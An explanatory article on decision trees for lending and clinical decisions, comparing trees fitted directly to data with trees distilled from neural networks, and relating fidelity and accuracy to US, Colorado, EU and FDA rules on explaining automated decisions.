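# Decision trees for explainable decisions in finance and healthcare, and whether distilling a deep network into a tree keeps them explainable

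## Decision trees, deep networks and distillation

A decision tree is a predictive model that puts a case through a sequence of yes/no tests and returns the prediction stored where the sequence ends. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate risks such as a patient's risk of heart disease. Both work largely with tabular data, which has one row for each applicant or patient and one column for each recorded fact. A single tree appeals to them because anyone can read the tests behind a decision. Deep neural networks predict very well on many tasks but don't provide a readable list of tests. Distillation aims to combine some of the strengths of both by first training a network, then training a tree to imitate the network's outputs. Whether the resulting tree still explains decisions depends a good deal on how the lender or hospital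 uses it.

### A small loan tree

A hypothetical lender has records of 1,000 past loans and a decision tree with three tests. The first test is whether debt payments take more than 40% of the applicant's monthly income. If they do, the next test is whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. If debt payments take 40% or less, the next test is whether the applicant has been in their current job for less than six months. Each of the four end points stores the default rate among past borrowers who reached it. The lender refuses applicants who reach an end point with a default rate above 20%.

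| Debt payments over 40% of income? | Second test | Past borrowers | Defaulted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missed a payment: yes | 100 | 30 (30%) | Refuse |
| Yes | Missed a payment: no | 200 | 24 (12%) | Approve |
| No | Under six months in job: yes | 100 | 24 (24%) | Refuse |
| No | Under six months in job: no | 600 | 24 (4%) | Approve |

Ana's debt payments take 46% of her income and she missed a payment in March, so she answers yes twice and ends at 30%, and the lender refuses her application. The test at the top is the root of the tree, the end points are its leaves, and the two tests Ana met are her decision path. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path, which is two here. Ana's time in her job did not affect the refusal, because that test is not on her path. In an ordinary tree like this one, each test compares one input with a threshold or category,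 and each case follows one path.

In *REASONX*, which presents a tool for querying decision trees, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) also treat a path as a rule that joins its tests with "and", and this rule explains the prediction. They consider trees intelligible unless they are large. Ana's path through a full tree of depth 10 would be only ten tests long, but the tree would have 1,024 leaves, and nobody would take in the whole lending policy by reading it.

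Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the outcome. If a refusal counts as a prediction of default, the loan tree correctly predicts the outcome for 54 of the 200 borrowers it would refuse and 752 of the 800 it would approve, which gives an accuracy of 80.6%. A lender who approved everybody would score 89.8%, because only 102 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, analysts often use AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a defaulter) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The loan tree scores 0.74, and approving everybody scores 0.5. A real evaluation would compute these figures on loans that weren't used to build the tree.

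### Why ensembles and networks have no path to read

A tree ensemble, which averages the outputs of many trees (a random forest) or adds them up (gradient boosting), usually predicts better than a single tree but is harder to explain. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) compares the two on a survey of about 4,000 people, where the task is to predict household income. A single tree that can be fully explained in four sentences accounts for 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. An ensemble of 500 trees, each of depth 6, accounts for 55%. But each of those trees has 64 leaves, so writing out the ensemble takes 32,000 rules. Each household follows one path through each of the 500 trees, and the prediction is the sum of the values at the leaves it reaches. Liu and colleagues recall that Leo Breiman, the statistician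 behind random forests, gave them an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Their own method narrows the gap between readable and accurate models by cutting the 32,000 rules to ten while still accounting for 50% of the variation.

A deep network has no paths at all. It consists of layers of units, and each unit does a small sum: it multiplies every number coming in by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero:

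output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. It has 32 units in its first layer, 16 in its second, and a single output, the predicted cost. The network is tiny by current standards, but a unit in its second layer still holds a weighted mixture of 32 weighted mixtures of everything on the patient's form. If a loan network of this shape gave such a unit the value 1.7 for Ana, no English phrase would describe what that value measured.

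Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, give two reasons to doubt that a network can be explained by working out what each unit means. First, a network spreads its representation of a case over a whole layer, so the effect of one unit depends on what all the other units in that layer are doing. Second, the network may base its prediction on a very large number of weak regularities in the training data, and nothing inside it separates the real ones from accidents of the sample. Frosst and Hinton conclude that it is wiser to stop trying to interpret individual units and to train a tree that reproduces the network's behaviour by different means.

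### Distillation

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with the earlier idea of compressing many models into one. Large models take a lot of computation to run for many users, so Hinton and his colleagues trained a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the correct answers alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs.

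The improvement comes from soft labels, which are the teacher's predicted probabilities used as training targets. Suppose a lender's records label two past borrowers "repaid". A network might give the first a 3% chance of default and the second 38%, and a student trained on those figures has evidence that the second borrower closely resembles people who default. The records alone do not contain this information for either borrower. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that if the teacher is too confident, its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the soft labels look like ordinary labels and the benefit is lost.

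The student need not be a network. A distilled tree, in the sense that matters here, is an ordinary tree that an analyst has trained to reproduce a network. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general problem in one line. Given a teacher h, find the student g, from some family of readable models, that minimises

L(g, h) + λR(g)

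L measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, R grows with the student's size, and λ sets how much fit the analyst will give up for a smaller model. The expression doesn't include what actually happened to the borrowers. In practice people often mix in the true labels, as Hinton and colleagues and Frosst and Hinton did, but leaving them out makes the next distinction easy to see.

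### Following the network and being right

Fidelity measures how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, while accuracy measures how closely outputs match what really happened. If the teacher wrongly predicts that a borrower will default and the student does the same, the student's prediction is faithful to the teacher but inaccurate. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented both measures in the mid-1990s, well before the term "distillation" was in use.

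Suppose Ben took out a loan before the lender used any model, and repaid it in full. Given his old application, a network now estimates his risk of default at 35%, which would mean refusal. A tree distilled from the network estimates 33%, which would also mean refusal. The tree is faithful to the network in Ben's case, but its prediction is wrong because he repaid. A second distilled tree with slightly different thresholds might estimate 10% and correctly approve him, even though it would be unfaithful to the network in his case.

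Over a whole set of cases, the two measures are loosely related. Craven and Shavlik trained networks on 303 heart-disease records and extracted trees from them, with somewhat more complicated tests than Ana's. On the test data, the networks were right for 84.5% of patients and the extracted trees for 81.8%, while tree and network agreed on 94.1%. If the diagnosis is a plain yes or no, one of the two is right whenever they disagree, so the figures imply that only the network was right for about 4.3% of patients and only the tree for about 1.6%. A conventional tree grown directly from the records was right for 71.0%, so imitating the network produced a much more accurate tree here.

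High fidelity to the network does not guarantee a good model, as Eshbaugh's insurance example shows. The student, a linear equation rather than a tree, captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network itself captured 87% of the variation in costs, and a linear equation fitted directly to the costs captured 78%. The student therefore reproduced most of the network's behavior but lost its advantage in accuracy. These are single figures from one dataset, with no spread reported, and a tree might have performed differently.

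A student can also be more accurate than its teacher, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* when they distilled image-recognition networks into students of identical design. They point out that this is only possible when the copying fails, since a perfect copy makes exactly the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and so clearly stronger than the student, students that copied it more closely tended to be more accurate, though not always. This case is closer to distilling a strong network into a small tree.

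### A tree as replacement, a tree as explanation

Which of the two measures matters more depends on the job the tree is doing, and there are two quite different jobs.

In the first, the tree replaces the network, which is used only during training. Frosst and Hinton write, "At test time, we use the decision tree as our model." Suppose Ana's lender obtained its three-test tree by distillation and now uses it to decide every application. Her path through the tree is then the procedure that produced her refusal, just as it would be if the lender had fitted the tree directly to its records. The path therefore cannot misstate how the decision was made. If she had not missed a payment, with all else the same, she would have landed on 12% and got the loan. The tree may well contain bad rules, some of them inherited from the network, but a reviewer can find them by reading it.

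Replacing a network with a distilled tree reduces accuracy. On handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton's network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. Their distilled tree reached 96.76%, and the same kind of tree trained only on the true labels reached 94.45%, so distillation closed about half of the gap between the label-trained tree and the network. Theirs was a soft decision tree, whose nodes weigh all the inputs together and send a case down both branches with different probabilities, so it is harder to read than Ana's. *REALM* (2026) describes substituting a simple model for a network as a common strategy, but warns that a single simple model often loses accuracy when approximating a highly nonlinear network.

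In the second job, the network keeps making the decisions and the tree, usually called a surrogate, describes them. According to *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), a surrogate that is similar enough to the opaque model can be "interpreted in its place". Ana's path is still "debt payments over 40% of income, and a missed payment", and the network did refuse her. But the network used everything on her form, and a different combination of facts may have led to the refusal. If she clears her record and applies again, the network may refuse her even though the tree implies approval.

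Even the confidence figure at a leaf can mean something different in a surrogate tree. State and colleagues define a leaf's confidence, in a tree fitted to real outcomes, as the estimated probability of the outcome the leaf predicts. In a surrogate, it is the estimated probability that the network gives the same output as the leaf. If a surrogate leaf is marked "refuse, 90%", the network refuses about nine in ten such applicants, but the figure does not measure how many of them would default.

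Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks this second job is a mistake wherever the stakes are high. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, she argues, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the people receiving them can't tell whether theirs is one of those. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports a similar level of agreement but calls the trees trustworthy as explanations "in most cases". The researchers trained their networks to stay close to small trees, and the networks agreed with their distilled trees on 89% of cases on average, across datasets that included critical-care and HIV patients. Both readings are fair, because 89% agreement is useful for studying a network's general behaviour but still leaves patients in the other 11% with a false account of their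 own treatment.

Rudin's other objection applies even to a copy with very high fidelity, because two models can give the same answers while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race had weight in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a copy could use race and match the scores well even if COMPAS never used it.

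An exact copy would remove the disagreements, and for some models one exists. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) shows how to build a single tree that gives the same output as a whole ensemble on every possible input, although finding the smallest such tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the ensemble grows. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) does the same for networks, using trees whose tests each combine many inputs. Rudin notes that anyone with a perfectly faithful and readable copy could discard the original. But an exact tree can be far too big to understand, and a test on a weighted sum of thirty inputs would explain little to Ana. The distilled trees that people can read are usually approximations.

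If a distilled tree replaces the network, anyone choosing or reviewing it needs to know how much accuracy the lender or hospital loses, and whether the tree is at least more accurate than one fitted directly to the same data. If the network still makes the decisions, they need to know how often the explanation a person gets from the tree is not the real reason for the decision.

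## What explanations lenders and clinicians have to give

A lender in the United States that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the real reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. Colorado and the European Union also have rules about automated decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on software that advises clinicians. These rules and guidance set conditions for explanations that are much easier to meet with some models than with others, but none of them requires a decision tree or any other particular type of model.

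### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account must give the applicant a statement of reasons, usually called an adverse action notice. The reasons must be "specific" and the "principal reason(s) for the adverse action", and they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

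Under Regulation B, an explanation isn't specific enough if it only cites the lender's internal standards or says that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. So it would not be enough for Ana's lender to write that her estimated risk was 30% and its limit is 20%. It would have to say that the 30% came from the size of her debt payments and the payment she missed in March.

The word "principal" means that the lender need not list every reason. This hardly matters for Ana, because her path has only two tests. A decision by a network that used every fact on her form is harder to explain, because somebody has to decide which facts counted most. Lenders that derive reason codes from tree ensembles face the same problem.

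The phrase "actually considered or scored" matters most for distilled trees. If the tree has replaced the network, the tests on Ana's path are the factors the lender considered. If the lender still uses the network to decide and takes the reasons for its notice from a surrogate tree, the notice is accurate only if the network relied on the same facts. Suppose the network rejected Ana mainly because she had applied for three other loans that month. People who do that often have large debts and missed payments too, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the network's refusals without using loan applications at all. Ana's notice would then correctly state that she had large debts and missed payments, but these would not be the main reason she was refused. She might spend a year paying down her debts, apply to several lenders at once, and be refused again.

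The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has twice published its view of how the standard applies to complex models. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In 2023 it addressed the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. It said that lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on the checklist when the sample reasons did not accurately or specifically identify their own (CFPB, 2024). If a decision depended on a factor missing from the checklist, the lender would have to write out the reason instead of ticking the closest match.

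The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with other guidance, for a total of 67 documents that day, according to CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page. Lenders must still describe the factors they actually considered, because that duty is in the regulation and the circulars only explained how the bureau read the law. But lenders have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to AI, and it is now harder to predict how strictly the bureau will enforce it.

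The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July according to *CFPB Rule Summaries*, a digest from NASCUS, the association of state credit union supervisors. The bureau lists three main changes. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes aimed at particular groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons a lender gives for a refusal. Another rule in May dropped denial reasons from the small-business loan data that lenders must report to the government, but that data is separate from the notice a lender gives the applicant.

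### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also need to understand their models for their own purposes, since a flawed model can lose money on thousands of loans before anyone notices. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Reserve's letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), replaces SR 11-7 from April 2011. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

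OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) probably covers decision trees, whether fitted directly to data or distilled from a network. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes that have no such theory behind them. A finished tree resembles a rule-based process, but its design rests on statistical theory if an algorithm chose the tests by analysing past loans or a network's outputs. The same three tests might fall outside the guidance if a credit manager wrote them down from experience. The guidance also covers ordinary neural networks, but not generative AI or AI agents.

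The guidance contains very little about explanations. The attachment to the Federal Reserve's letter, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not use the word "explainability". The closest passage is about conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. Reviewers can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the agencies suggest that different assessments may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They do not define an interpretability measure or set a minimum standard for one. A surrogate tree could plausibly serve as such a measure, but the text does not single it out.

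Other parts of the guidance, such as outcomes analysis, also affect what a surrogate can do for a bank. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, so it tests accuracy, not fidelity. If a network makes the lending decisions, the bank has to compare the network's own predictions with the loans that defaulted, and cannot use a tree's predictions instead, even if the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time.

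The Federal Reserve also describes "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise a model and have enough influence to get it changed. A reviewer can easily challenge the loan tree by asking why the job test uses six months instead of twelve, then trying both on past loans. With a surrogate tree, the reviewer could be questioning a threshold that the network never applied.

The agencies do not treat any of this guidance as binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. According to the OCC, the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. A bank could follow SR 26-2 closely and still breach Regulation B by sending Ana an inaccurate notice.

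### Colorado's new rules

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one on automated decisions. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lending, insurance, employment, housing, education, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. A lender therefore can't avoid the law by having an employee sign off on whatever the network recommends.

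If the result is a refusal or materially worse terms, the business has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it. It must also offer a simple way to find out what kinds of personal data it used and where they came from. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and can request a human review, which the business must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

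For a review to count as a human review under the law, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, though the business does not have to reveal source code or a network's weights. A reviewer can read those factors directly from the loan tree, but a surrogate only provides a good guess at them, which will be wrong for some applicants.

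The statute leaves much of the detail to the state's attorney general, whose department published draft rules in August. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required businesses to describe the principal reasons for an adverse outcome "with specificity". In the department's examples, citing "internal standards or policies" is too vague, but citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment as the basis for the decision is specific enough. Ana would then know which facts counted against her, but not that the limit for debt payments was 40% of income, which she could learn from her path.

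Under the same draft, a business that relied on a score would also have to disclose the score and identify the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant pays a larger deposit because a system rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and a credit score. Ana's lender would have to disclose the 30% as well as the debt payments and the missed payment.

According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), a business would not comply with the August draft if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. This requirement would be a serious obstacle for a lender that can explain its network only through a surrogate.

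Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes an October revision of the draft, which refined the duties on disclosure and human review after more than sixty public comments. The department adopted its rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that they include the 30-day disclosure, the right to correct data and the right to request human review. A business that refuses a review on grounds of commercial reasonableness must support the refusal with specific evidence. National Law Review's summary does not mention the August wording on principal reasons, so a lender should check the adopted version of Rule 6.4 before relying on the examples above.

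Lenders may not need to send a separate notice under Colorado's law, because a notice sent under the federal credit laws is enough if it also meets the state's requirements. Most hospitals have less to do, because the law generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. The AI company xAI has sued to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction. By court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

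### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. She wanted to know how the company had assessed her. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it had neither given her "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor properly explained why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision did not know what the company now had to disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court.

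The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer must be able to tell from the description which of her personal data the company used and how, so that she can understand the decision and challenge it. The Austrian courts still have to settle the dispute itself, but the Court's interpretation binds other national courts facing a similar question.

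The Court added that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. For example, a network as small as Eshbaugh's insurance network would have 897 weights and constants if it took in ten facts about Ana. The lender could print all of them in a letter, and Ana could confirm with a calculator that the arithmetic led to a refusal, but she still wouldn't know whether the missed payment had mattered.

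A small tree is also an algorithm, so a lender should be careful about sending one to an applicant as the explanation. The three-test loan tree would probably satisfy the Court's concern, since it fits in a few lines and most applicants could follow it, but a printed tree with 1,024 leaves almost certainly would not. With either tree, it would be safer to tell Ana which tests were applied to her and what the results meant for her application.

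The Court suggested that one way to do this is to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The loan tree makes this straightforward. Ana would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment. If her debt payments had taken 40% of her income or less, the result would have depended on how long she had been in her job.

A lender that uses a network can provide the same kind of information without a tree by changing one entry on Ana's form and running the network again. It should not read the answer from a surrogate tree, because the ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" and a surrogate is a different procedure. The surrogate could still help staff find changes worth trying, as long as they check each one on the network.

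A company also cannot withhold an explanation simply by calling its model a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's. The Court also held that a country cannot have a rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Colorado, by contrast, lets a business withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it has done so.

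The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so the postponement may not cover it, and lenders should take advice before relying on the later date. The right under the GDPR already applies.

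### Software that advises clinicians

American rules on medical software make it easier to market software whose recommendations a clinician can check. They do not give patients a general right to know how a model reached its recommendation.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets the conditions for this exclusion. One condition is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

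Suppose a program warns that a patient has a high risk of heart disease, and shows that it did so because her blood pressure is above 160 and she smokes. Her doctor can measure her blood pressure again, or notice that the record is out of date and the patient quit smoking ten years ago. If the program displays only "high risk: 83%", the doctor has nothing to check and can only accept the number or ignore it.

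A decision path gives the doctor a good start, but it doesn't show why the threshold is 160, how many past patients reached the same leaf, or whether those patients resembled her own patient. A hospital choosing such a tool should ask for that information along with the tree.

A surrogate tree is a weaker basis for review. The doctor could confirm that her patient satisfied every test on the tree's path and still not have checked the network's recommendation, because the network may have relied on something else.

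Software that fails the FDA's condition counts as a medical device, so the FDA's rules for devices apply. A hospital may still use an opaque network that has met those rules. To be excluded from the definition of a device, software must also meet the statute's other conditions. Software that analyses medical images, for example, remains a device however clear its explanations are. The exclusion also covers only software for health professionals, so the FDA continues to apply its device policies to programs that meet the definition of a device and are intended for patients or caregivers.

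### A checklist for the explanation

Regulation B protects loan applicants, the FDA's condition concerns clinicians, and SR 26-2 is for people inside a bank. The rules also differ in what they require, and none contains all four of the requirements below in full. But an explanation that meets all four would meet much of what any one of the rules requires.

| The explanation must be | How to test it | What failure looks like |
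|---|---|---|
| The real reason | Change the stated fact, run the model that makes the decision again, and see whether its estimate moves | Ana's notice blames a missed payment, but the network gives the same estimate without it |
| Specific to the person | Compare the explanations for people refused on different facts | Ana and an applicant with a new job both receive a letter about "internal standards" |
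| Intelligible | Ask someone like the intended reader which facts counted and how | Ana receives 897 numbers |
| Open to challenge | Correct a wrong fact and see whether the decision can change | Ana proves that she made the March payment, but nobody can reconsider the refusal |

The test for the real reason can miss one when two facts are each enough for a refusal, because changing only one of them has no effect. The reviewer should then change both together. The reviewer should also run the test on the model that makes the decisions. If the network decides but the reviewer tests the surrogate tree, the test will always confirm the tree's explanation.

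If a tree has replaced the network, the path through the tree is the real reason for the decision, but the lender can still fail the rest of the checklist. The path may be too long to follow, or its tests may use inputs that mean nothing to an applicant, such as "behavioural score 7 below 0.42". The lender may also have no procedure for correcting a record and running the tree again.

A surrogate can do well on the other three requirements but fail the first. Its reasons may be short, personal and easy to dispute, which adds to the danger because neither Ana nor her lender would have cause to doubt them.

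## Fitting a single tree to the data

A lender or hospital can fit a decision tree directly to its own records, without training a network first. Standard software does this in well under a second, so a directly fitted tree is the obvious benchmark for a distilled one.

### Choosing the tests

Suppose a lender has records of 100 applicants, 30 of whom defaulted. The algorithm looks for the yes/no test that best separates the defaulters from everyone else. CART, a method from 1984 that is still the usual default, measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If a share p of the group defaulted, then

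Gini impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes, if the same person can be drawn twice. It is 0 when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 when exactly half defaulted. For the 100 applicants, it is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42.

The algorithm now tries the test "debt payments over 40% of income?"

| Group | Applicants | Defaulted | Gini impurity |
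|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.420 |
| Over 40% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 0.495 |
| 40% or less | 60 | 8 (13%) | 0.231 |

Weighting each group's impurity by its share of the applicants gives 0.4 × 0.495 + 0.6 × 0.231, or about 0.337, so the test lowers impurity by about 0.083. Impurity falls even though the applicants with large debts are more mixed than the original 100, because the other group is larger and much purer.

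The algorithm repeats this calculation for every possible threshold on every input. If all 100 applicants have different debt ratios, there are 99 places to put the threshold, and 20 inputs like that give 1,980 candidate tests. The test with the lowest impurity becomes the root. The algorithm then repeats the search within each of the two groups. It stops splitting a group when it reaches a depth limit, when the group has too few cases, or when all the group's members had the same outcome. The 40% threshold in Ana's refusal would come from this search, even if no credit manager believed that 40% was a meaningful level of debt.

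The lender cares about mistakes, but impurity can identify useful tests that a count of mistakes would miss. Suppose a test splits the 100 applicants into 50 with 24 defaults and 50 with 6. Most people in both groups repaid, so the best guess is "repaid" for everybody, and the number of mistakes stays at 30. Impurity, however, falls from 0.42 to 0.355 because one group has four times the default rate of the other, and later tests can build on that difference. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared several such measures on 109 datasets and found that trees grown one test at a time are significantly more accurate with Gini impurity than with a plain count of mistakes.

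### Pruning

An algorithm that keeps splitting will eventually fit chance patterns in its sample. If a leaf holds only three past borrowers, all of whom defaulted, it provides very little evidence about whether a fourth would default. So analysts usually grow a large tree and then prune it, removing tests that don't reduce mistakes by enough to justify the extra leaf.

Mistakes in Ana's loan tree should again be weighted by their cost. All four leaves have default rates below 50%, so counting every mistake equally would prune the tree to a single leaf that approves everybody. The lender's 20% limit implies that a default costs four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. The table uses that weighting for the mistakes on the 1,000 past borrowers, then adds a penalty of 22 for each leaf.

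| Tree | Leaves | Cost of mistakes | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 4 | 338 | 426 |
| Job test removed | 3 | 358 | 424 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 408 | 430 |

With this penalty the lender would drop the job test and keep the other two, but with a penalty of 10 it would keep all three. Analysts usually set the penalty by cross-validation. They divide the records into, say, five parts, build the tree on four, evaluate it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They then choose the penalty that does best on the held-out parts.

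### Searching for the best tree

CART is greedy. It takes the best test available at each split and never reconsiders it. This can fail badly when tests are useful only in combination. Suppose salaried borrowers always default on long loans and never on short ones, self-employed borrowers do the reverse, and all four groups are the same size. Job type and loan length together predict every default, but neither test lowers impurity on its own, so CART has no basis for choosing either.

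An optimal tree avoids this because the algorithm judges whole trees. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the usual goal for an optimal sparse tree, where "sparse" means having few leaves. Among all trees up to a chosen depth, find the one that minimises

share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.02, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 2% of all cases. This method applies the penalty while building the tree, whereas CART applies it after growing the tree.

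Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many possible trees. Software that searches for optimal trees usually begins by turning every input into yes/no tests such as "debt ratio above 40%". With 758 of these tests, a tree of depth 2 has three places to fill, which gives about 436 million combinations. A tree of depth 3 has seven places and over 10²⁰ combinations. The algorithms can avoid much of this search because, once the first test is fixed, the best subtree on the left does not depend on the one on the right. They solve the two sides separately, store the results in case the same group of people comes up again, and skip any first test that cannot lead to a better tree than the best found so far.

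Searching for an optimal tree is still slow. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), CART took 0.02 seconds or less, while an optimal method took from 0.03 seconds to more than an hour, depending on the dataset. In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) ran a full search on five larger datasets, including one of 150,000 borrowers and one of about 100,000 hospital records of people with diabetes. The median time was 7 seconds at depth 2 and 98 seconds at depth 3. At depth 4, most searches reached the ten-minute limit or ran out of memory.

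Two shortcuts make the search much faster. Tu and Fan search only 20 promising yes/no facts at a time and merge records that look identical on those facts, which cuts the median time at depth 4 to 18 seconds. Babbar and colleagues search the top of the tree thoroughly and use a greedy method to choose the tests near the leaves, where a poor choice affects fewer people. Their method is often more than 100 times faster than competing methods. Both shortcuts give up the guarantee that no better tree exists, but seem to lose very little accuracy. In Tu and Fan's comparison with the full search, accuracy on new cases differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average.

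Optimal trees are modestly more accurate than CART trees of the same depth. van der Linden and colleagues found a gain of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. CART without a depth limit did as well as optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times larger. On electricity-market data with ten thousand training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was roughly as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. Someone who will never read the tree can therefore use CART. For a lender that wants to print its whole policy on one page, the search is probably worth ten minutes of computing. But the 109 datasets had at most eight numeric inputs each, and credit files often have many more, so I would not rely on the exact size of the gain in lending.

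Researchers have argued since the 1990s that optimal trees may fit more accidental patterns along with the real ones, because the search for them is more thorough. Van der Linden and colleagues found that tuning the size of the tree largely removes this problem. A tree that is too deep can still overfit. In Tu and Fan's results, accuracy on the training records kept rising up to depth 7, but accuracy on new cases peaked at depth 3 for the 150,000 borrowers and at depth 4 for the diabetes records.

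### Trees in the clinic

A doctor can see every threshold in a small tree and compare it with what she knows. A fact can also affect the tree's prediction for some patients and not others, just as time in a job matters in the loan tree only for applicants with smaller debts. A regression formula includes such a combination only if somebody thinks of it and adds a term for it. Many clinical protocols already branch this way, so the format is familiar.

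The tree in *A novel risk classification system for 30-day mortality in children undergoing surgery* is three tests deep and sorts children into five groups, whose risk of dying within 30 days ranges from under 1% to 38.6%. The researchers required at least 40 children in each group. They also built trees on two years of records and tested them on a third year, and got consistent results whichever year they held back.

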